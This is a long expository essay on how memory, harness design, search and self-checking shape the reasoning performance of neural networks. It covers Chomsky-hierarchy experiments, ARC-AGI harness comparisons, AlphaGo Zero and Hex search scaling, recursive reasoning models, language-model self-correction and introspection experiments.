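In 2022, before chain of thought was common, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much different kinds of memory help in practice. For *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, they trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory that the simplest machine for solving them needs. The easiest problems need only a fixed number of internal states. Harder ones require a stack, from which the machine can take only the top item, or a tape, on which it can move back and forth and read anything.

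The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. A network that had only memorised patterns in short inputs would do badly on the long ones. The researchers counted a task as solved if the best of ten training runs got at least 90% of the output symbols right.

| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | Transformer |
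|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| All 15 tasks: number solved | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

(The first five rows give the percentage of correct symbols on the longer inputs, where guessing scores 50%.)

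The pattern matches what each memory can do. If a network puts the letters of "cat" on a stack, the "t" ends up on top, so taking them off gives "tac". To write "catcat", it has to read the letters in their original order twice, which is easy with a tape. Delétang and colleagues looked inside a stack network that had learned to reverse strings and found that it put every symbol on the stack, then removed them one by one. More training data did not make up for the wrong kind of memory. Some networks fitted the training lengths perfectly but did no better than guessing on longer inputs.

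A network with memory also failed when it had too few steps. The method for multiplying two long numbers takes many more steps than the numbers have digits, but the tape network gets only about one step per symbol. This probably explains its score of 58.5%.

The experiments also show a gap between what a network can represent and what training finds. In theory, a plain recurrent network with unlimited precision and time can run any program, but the trained ones solved only the four tasks that require no memory beyond a fixed number of states. The transformers barely beat guessing at deciding whether the number of ones is odd, even though this is the lamp problem, which is in TC0. The researchers suspect the labels that mark each symbol's position. The test inputs included positions absent from training, and the networks' internal activity on long inputs looked quite different from anything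 in training. The transformers in the table also had no chain of thought, since they could not read their own output, so their poor results are weak evidence about current language models. As Delétang and colleagues point out, a failure only means that their training did not find working weights, and such weights may still exist.

A more recent experiment let transformers write their own memory. Brösamle and Eckstein trained models to solve very hard sudokus by imitating a standard search program, which fills in a cell, continues until it hits a contradiction and then goes back. Some models wrote one long chain of thought. Others stopped every 512 tokens, summarised the state of the search and continued from the summary alone.

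For such a search, the summary can stay short however long the search runs, because the program needs only the current grid and the guesses it might still undo. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that, in general, when a transformer uses summaries, the text it has to keep in context grows with the memory used by the program it imitates, rather than with the program's running time, as it does in an ordinary chain of thought.

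Six-layer models that summarised did well, but six-layer models that used one long chain did badly on the longest puzzles, even though they had trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved this problem, so a bigger network partly made up for the worse memory. More precise arithmetic made almost no difference.

A larger model that used summaries was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens to solve. It solved 99.96% of a random test sample and 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which take one million to nine million tokens each. It had learned a procedure that worked on problems hundreds or thousands of times longer than its training examples. But the researchers had designed the summaries to contain exactly what the search program needs, so the model did not have to work out what was worth remembering. In an unfamiliar game, a model has to decide this for itself.

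### Tests with unchanged weights

Developers can also change the memory around a finished network without retraining it. In July 2026 OpenAI did this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that scores players by how few actions they use. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

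OpenAI changed both rules. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced old material with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this scale.

The model scored higher while using fewer tokens, so the improvement did not come from more thinking. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to reconstruct its earlier conclusions. This fits the theory, in which later steps help when they can use the results of earlier ones.

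OpenAI changed two things at once, and its post gives no score for either alone. It also switched the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, which could have given the model more room. OpenAI says the two limits are close, because most of the text is game grids in which each character is one token.

Training is a more serious confound. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, but the official harness deleted that reasoning, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not been trained to handle. A model trained to expect the deletion might have written fuller notes, and its score might have dropped much less. The 25-point difference therefore measures how much this model depends on its memory, and probably overstates how much memory would add to a model that had learned to work without it.

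The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* defends the official harness as a test of the model without external aids. But any harness has to determine what a model sees before each move, and deleting the model's earlier thoughts is as much a choice as keeping them, which human testers could do. The article's objection to the ranking is stronger, because the two models were tested under different conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the official harness, without OpenAI's two settings. OpenAI also used the public games, while the official scores come from an unpublished "semi-private" set. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

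ARC Prize itself ran the next comparison, in September 2026, with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. The Standard harness let the model carry forward whatever visible notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the semi-private games are the best results from each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published the full set:

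| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, the adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. More effort raises scores a great deal on the Standard harness above the "low" setting, but hardly at all with the adapter. This is possibly because, without the adapter, the model spends much of its effort recovering information it has lost. But every adapter score is close to 100%, so the games may be too easy to show a benefit from more effort. Across all the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, including public ones, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

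In the bottom row, reasoning effort is set to "none", so there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain must come from something other than preserved reasoning, either the way the adapter handles long histories or some other difference between the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, "none" also beats "low" by a wide margin, which ARC Prize does not explain. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

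ARC Prize found that Astra had written those notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the games, in which a single line could record the level, the lengths of moving parts or an ordered plan of several moves. So the model already had a memory under the Standard harness, but it had to write that memory itself. The adapter replaced this with a memory that saved more of the model's work automatically.

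In the earlier notation, ARC Prize showed that one program *p* has a higher score *V*(*p*, *d*) on the second design than on the first. This doesn't establish that the bound *B*(*d*) is higher, because a network with different weights might also reach 100% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize says this harness supplies all the information each game requires, and it expects a future general intelligence to succeed with it. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score on the same harness from 7.8% to 62.7%, without any change to the memory around the model.

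Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, crediting the new model with the adapter's effect too. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake itself. The article also cites *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. For example, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate listed for Astra from 4.2% to 2% and then back.

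The altered figures TNW lists are for other benchmarks, but the ARC-AGI-3 score also changed before publication, from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post. In the table, the adapter scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have innocently switched runs, although that leaves 0.09 of a percentage point unexplained. The comparison between harnesses doesn't depend on OpenAI's post, since ARC Prize published both sets of results.

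The training confound applies to Astra as well, because OpenAI designed the adapter's features for its own models. The confound would matter less if models improved with harnesses built by other companies. In one case TNW mentions, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia. But TNW does not say what the harness contained, and it may have given the model tools as well as a better memory.

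## Search: trying alternatives before answering

A chess program that always plays the first move its network suggests cannot check whether that move loses a queen. With search, the program tries moves on an internal copy of the board and compares the resulting positions before choosing one. The network and its weights stay the same, so search is a change to the system architecture, though it also uses more computing.

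### How a search works

A chess program proposes some moves, looks ahead to the possible replies, and evaluates the resulting positions before choosing. Suppose White is considering capturing a pawn or retreating a bishop, and Black has two sensible replies to each. The program estimates White's chance of winning after each reply as 80% and 10% for the capture, and 60% and 55% for the retreat. A good opponent will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the program values the capture at 10% and the retreat at 55%, and chooses the retreat.

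The number of lines grows very quickly with search depth. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means examining 30^6, or 729 million, lines. If a network proposes only the three most promising moves at each step, 3^6 = 729 lines remain, but the search never examines a good move that the network left out. If the right move is among the three 95% of the time, the search includes the best six-move line only 0.95^6, or about 74%, of the time.

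### Go with and without search

Board games are good for measuring the effect of search because researchers can switch search off and change nothing else. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
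|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat a European professional in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 points. If the scale held over a gap that large, the full program would beat its own network more than 100,000 times for each loss. DeepMind also tested two changes to the network architecture. Each added around 600 points, so search added more than both combined.

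Search also contributed a lot to the figure for the network alone. During training, the network proposed moves, a search improved on them, and training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's next proposals closer to the search's choices. The next search started from those better proposals. DeepMind trained another network of the same design on expert human games instead. It was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

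### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and then let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the computing during play, down to the minimum of one position per move.

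Whether extra training or extra search uses less computing overall depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes a million units of computing and each move takes 15. Training ten times as much takes nine million more units and reduces each move to 1 unit, so it saves computing overall after about 640,000 moves. A program with many users will easily pass that number, but for a single hard problem it makes more sense to search. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had thought a given improvement would take much less computing during play than in training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

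This exchange rate suggests that search can substitute for training, at least in Hex. Perfect play is the limit for both, and Jones's best programs played about evenly against a perfect opponent on a 9×9 board. But the training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much training as a 9×9 one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate with search comes from Jones's work on Hex.

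### Chess without search

A network can perform well using stored results. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", describes a transformer with 270 million parameters trained to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would rate each legal move. To play, the transformer rates every legal move once and the program picks the highest-rated one, without examining the opponent's possible replies. The program reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans.

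It did worse against other programs. This table gives the ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero without search, it uses the stronger of the two ways to play.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss's transformer | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish, as used to rate the training moves | | 2,711 |

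Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. The transformer finished 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, which means Stockfish should score about 91% against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether closing the gap would take a larger network or a new design. With the number of parameters fixed, going from 8 layers to 16 helped a little, but going to 32 did not. They mention that a transformer may learn to do something like a search across its layers, in which case "without search" would mean only that the software around the network does no searching.

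The team also had to restore a little search. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, so the transformer could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost. When the transformer gave each of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the team used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

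The evidence suggests that a network stores the results of search rather than making search unnecessary. The transformer's training data contained 15.3 billion move ratings, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The transformer solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and only 1.3% of the puzzles started from a position in its training data, so it was not simply looking up answers. It had compressed billions of earlier searches into something that carries over to new positions. The Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also plays at grandmaster level without search, after learning from games that used it.

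Storing results works in chess because the rules never change, so a new position has a lot in common with old ones. If every problem had its own rules, far fewer stored results would be useful. In Chollet's terms, the stored results are skill, and search is one way for a system to acquire new skill.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has its own hidden rule, so the test is harder for a network that relies on stored results. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its much larger successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that tried combinations of simple operations by brute force could reach about 50%. Computing budgets made little difference in the 2024 contest. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, and ARC Prize (2024) reports that a parallel leaderboard with about a thousand times the budget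 made similar progress.

Some of the better entries adapted the network itself. In *Francois Chollet*, a June 2024 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet described a language model that scored 35% when its developer, Jack Cole, briefly retrained it on each test puzzle. Without that step, he said, such models scored 1 or 2%. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

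Six months later an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private puzzles.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates based on list prices, and ARC Prize has revised these estimates more than once. The first published figure for the smaller budget was $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, which Simon Willison recorded in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

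Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", because no amount of extra computing would have produced these results with GPT-4. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, perhaps guided by a second model that rates how promising they are, and compared this to AlphaZero's tree search. OpenAI had not explained the method, so this was an inference, as ARC Prize's post acknowledges.

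The token counts suggest that at least part of the gain came from making more attempts at each puzzle and using some procedure to pick an answer from them. Dividing the tokens by the number of puzzles and attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt with either budget, so the extra tokens went into more attempts of the same length. These figures don't show whether any search took place *within* an attempt. Training is another possible cause, since OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

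The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version and scored much lower. The Decoder reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores have since risen a lot, but ARC Prize believes leading models have overfitted to both sets of puzzles. If so, a high score on either is no longer good evidence that a model can search for an unfamiliar rule.

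### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that a much smaller system, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The result appeared to show what a new network architecture could do. The model improves an internal draft over several rounds instead of writing a chain of thought. Each draft replaces the one before, whereas a tree search keeps several alternatives open.

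Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, designed a model inspired by the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. It has a fast module for details and a slow module for the overall plan. The fast module updates its state twice while the plan stays fixed, and then the slow module updates the plan once. Each round repeats this cycle twice, for six updates in total. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle on a state early, after which further steps change almost nothing. In this model, each new plan is meant to make the fast module's state change again.

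An outer loop then feeds the result back in for another round, up to 16 times. Each module has four layers, so a signal can pass through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight layers. During training, the model receives a correction after every round, and a small extra output estimates whether to stop or continue.

The paper credited much of the success to the two-speed design but did not report results without it. Researchers test this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports several. ARC Prize first tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. The transformer scored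 within about 5 percentage points of the original model, though nobody had tuned its settings. It also used less computing, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

The outer loop mattered far more. Training with two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and training with eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using extra rounds during training rather than when answering. A model trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. This resembles AlphaGo Zero, where repeated work during training produced a network that answered better in a single pass.

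ARC Prize found another reason for the high score. The model receives only an input grid and a label identifying the puzzle when it answers. The worked examples that reveal the rule are in its training data, though the test answers are not, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which label. When ARC Prize trained it on the 400 evaluation puzzles without the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the examples for the puzzles in the test. The model cannot solve a puzzle with a new label without further training.

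### A smaller network that did better

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the two-speed design and scored higher. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps the question, a current answer and a set of working notes, all as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first prize in the contest's paper category (*ARC Prize 2025*).

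Jolicoeur-Martineau also published ablations, using a version for very hard sudokus that trained on 1,000 puzzles and faced 423,000 new ones.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| with two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| with fewer updates per round | 73.7% |
| with the older model's training shortcut | 56.5% |

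Two networks did worse than one, despite having twice as many parameters between them. The change in training had the largest effect. To save memory, training for the older model adjusted the weights using only the last two of the six updates in each round. Training for the new model traces errors back through a full cycle, and without this change almost all of the model's advantage disappears. The shortcut affected which weights training found, but not what the network could represent.

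Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the two-speed design. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses credit the repetition rather than the hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs over 16 steps and reports that the three which reuse their own output steadily correct more cells, while a plain transformer and an older kind of recurrent network stay at more than 30 wrong cells. Those two were not built to revise their answers, so their lack of improvement is unsurprising, but their lower accuracy suggests that revision helps. The benefit from repeated rounds at answer time is larger here than ARC Prize found, perhaps because the puzzles differ. In a sudoku, filling in one cell often depends on having filled in another, so a second round can achieve more.

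The Tiny Recursive Model's original results also leave unclear how much of its performance comes from its architecture, from computation at answer time, and from task-specific priors, as Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*.

In ARC Prize's ablation, an ordinary transformer nearly matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which in June 2025 had looked like strong evidence that a brain-like design beats sheer size. Claims about o3 deserve even more caution, because nobody outside OpenAI could remove its parts one at a time to test their effects. The rise from 5% to 87.5% shows that something other than making GPT-4 bigger made a great difference, but it doesn't show that search was responsible.

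### When more attempts stop helping

Using 172 times as much computing roughly halved o3's failures, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private puzzles and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public ones. If halving them again took another 172-fold increase, each puzzle would cost about $784,000. Two budgets are too few to establish a curve, but these returns look more like the polishing of Chollet's ball than like steady growth. After 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, o3 had still failed on 34 of the 400 public ones, including some that are easy for people.

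Jones saw returns level off in Hex too. For each trained network, a larger search helped little at first, then a lot, then little again. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model gained less from each extra round than from the first, and GPT-6 Astra hardly benefited from more reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its earlier work. The causes differ, since a player close to perfect has little left to gain, whereas o3 still had puzzles to solve.

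Extra attempts can stop helping while some puzzles remain unsolved, and simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a puzzle once in a thousand attempts. With 6 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 0.6%. With 1,024, it is 64%, but the system also has to pick out the right answer from over a thousand candidates.

Taking the most common of a model's answers can only raise its score to the share of puzzles on which it gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose 30% of its attempts at a puzzle give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one. With three attempts, the right answer sometimes wins the vote by luck. With a thousand, it almost never does, so the extra computing makes the result worse.

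A system gets past this limit if it can test its candidates. In Hex, the rules determine who has won. In ARC, a system can write a proposed rule as computer code and run it on the worked examples, and a wrong rule will usually fail on one of them. Chollet noted that o3's chains of thought are in ordinary language and cannot be run this way, so another model would have to judge them, and it might misjudge them on the unfamiliar puzzles where search is needed most.

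## Self-monitoring: noticing and correcting one's own errors

Search needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and for many problems the system has to judge its own work. Three abilities can help. The first is estimating *confidence*, as when a student in an exam says she is 70% sure of an answer. The second is *checking* a finished answer, as when she multiplies the result of a division by the divisor to see if she gets the original number. The third is *self-management*, which means inspecting or redirecting one's own processing while it is still going on, as when she realises halfway down a page of algebra that her method isn't working and tries another.

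A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Confidence estimates are accurate if, for example, about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are right. A student who knows she usually gets 70% of division problems right can rate every answer at 70% and be accurate on average, without knowing which ones are wrong. Language models have some ability to estimate their confidence. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models expressed their confidence in words, or predicted whether they would get a question right before answering it.

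### Self-management as a separate layer

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, and his former doctoral student Luc Beaudoin make the fullest case that self-management depends on design. From the 1980s, Sloman urged researchers to explore the "space of possible minds", all the ways an animal or machine could process information. In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Beaudoin says he developed part of the account in his thesis and that it later became part of Sloman's framework, H-CogAff.

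Beaudoin's *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”* describes three layers of mental processes. Suppose a woman can't find her keys. Reactive processes link a situation fairly directly to a response, so her hand goes to her coat pocket. Deliberative processes, which Beaudoin calls management, let her consider possibilities and make plans. She works out where she has been since she came home and decides which rooms to search first. Meta-management evaluates this deliberation. She notices that she has searched the same coat three times, concludes that she is going about the search badly, and phones the café where she had lunch.

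More deliberation might not have got her there, because she could have gone on making better plans for searching the flat. Beaudoin therefore regards meta-management as a difference in kind, whereas a larger working memory or the ability to plan further ahead is a difference of degree. Beaudoin also uses the word "alarm" for a mechanism that detects a need for rapid reassessment. Its effect depends on the connections between layers. In one mind an alarm might trigger only an immediate reaction, while in another it could reach meta-management and prompt a rethink of the whole approach.

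This is a good argument that self-management is a separate function, but a weaker one that it needs a new design in the sense that matters for Chollet's ceiling. Beaudoin offers no experiment that adds the layer and measures the result. He also uses "architecture" broadly enough to include things a system learns, such as the trained memory that chess masters and other experts rely on, which he calls "a learned architecture of access". By that standard, a network that learned to monitor itself might have a new architecture even though only its weights had changed. In the terms used earlier, it would be a better program on the same design, and the design's bound would not change.

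### What an imperfect checker allows

Suppose a system gets a problem right in one attempt out of ten, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 100 of the 190 accepted answers, or 53%, are right. If the system stops at the first answer its checker accepts, that answer is right 53% of the time, however many attempts the system may make. Allowing more attempts only makes it more likely that the checker will accept something.

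In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts,

chance that the first accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

| Share of attempts that are right | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

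A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be almost useless for hard ones. If one attempt in a thousand is right, a system that wants to be right 90% of the time needs a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 9,000. (A system can sometimes beat these figures by taking a vote among many accepted answers.)

Checking twice helps only if the second check makes different mistakes. Two independent checks that each accept 10% of wrong answers would together accept 1%. But a student who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will approve that answer however often she checks it. A network that checks its work with the same weights that produced it runs the same risk.

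### Correcting answers without outside help

In 2023 language models were bad at correcting themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 test used only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers. But Meta's Llama 2 fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds, and rewording the review instructions did not reliably improve accuracy.

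Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. That procedure gives the model a perfect checker, which it wouldn't have on a problem nobody had solved. Having copies of a model criticise each other's answers did not make up for the lack of such a checker. With nine responses per question, this kind of debate scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

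Reviewing its own answers is especially risky for a model that is usually right. If 95.5% of its first answers are correct, changing 5% of those to wrong ones lowers its accuracy by 4.8 points, which is more than the 4.5 points it could gain by fixing every error.

Training can teach a model to avoid this. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of competition-style mathematics problems called MATH. The model got two attempts at each problem and no hint about whether the first was right. Before the special training, the second attempt made things worse:

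| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

(The last two columns give shares of all problems.)

When the team trained the model to imitate its own successful corrections, it still spoiled many right answers. When they added examples in which a right answer stayed the same, it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. The successful method used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The first stage trained the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

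The second attempt went from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4, almost entirely because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before. On programming problems, where the team trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model fixed nearly twice as many wrong answers as before, up from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems. The gain from a second attempt rose from 3.0 points to 12.2.

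These results also help separate the effect of design from that of training. Letting a model reread and replace its answer is a small change to the system's design, and it made results worse when the model's weights were left unchanged. A version trained only to do well on a single attempt scored 61.8%, while the version trained for two attempts reached 64.4%. So with suitable training for each, the second attempt added about 2.6 percentage points. The second attempt also took more computing, so the gain may not be due to the design alone.

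### Recognising an answer before being able to give it

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. One reason is that recognising an answer can be easier than producing it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap. For each question, they had a model write 128 answers and score them itself, then kept only those with good scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example with the imperfect checker, it would be 43 percentage points (53% − 10%). The gap is positive whenever the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

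On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers, or became less accurate, with nearly every scoring method. Larger models did better, and with some methods the share of the possible improvement they achieved rose steadily with the computing used to train them. These models had only been pre-trained, with no specific training in checking answers, so much of this ability seems to come from adding resources to an existing design.

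When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size. The answers also became less varied. Presumably the models had learned to produce the good answers they could previously only recognise, so checking no longer helped. This looks like the diminishing returns in Chollet's ball analogy.

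In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how a gap arises between recognising a correct answer and supplying it. They trained models from four families on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the material. In every family, models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also lost the ability to supply answers sooner than the ability to recognise them. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts, such as old share prices and basketball scores.

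Yet the models were poor at rejecting outdated answers. When the researchers changed a fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A model in this state can't use its own judgement to remove the old answer. The experiments also tested memory rather than reasoning. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, where checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. Success at one kind of checking therefore doesn't guarantee success at the other.

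### Reports on internal activity

Checking a finished answer doesn't require access to the process that produced it. Researchers have tested for such access by changing a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, and asking the model whether it detects a change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read a request to talk about a concept such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get the pattern for that concept. He added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the detection before writing the word. The timing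 mattered because a model that had already written the word could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength that Lindsey found, so its typical performance is lower. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't simply make the model say yes more often, by repeating them with unrelated questions whose answer was no.

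Another of his tests more closely resembles noticing a mistake. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when they also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own.

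Lindsey stresses that the model still usually fails. It may also invent many of the details in its reports, such as how an injected thought "feels". His strictest criterion for introspection requires the network to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, rather than just turn the state into words. The experiments give only indirect evidence that the model does this.

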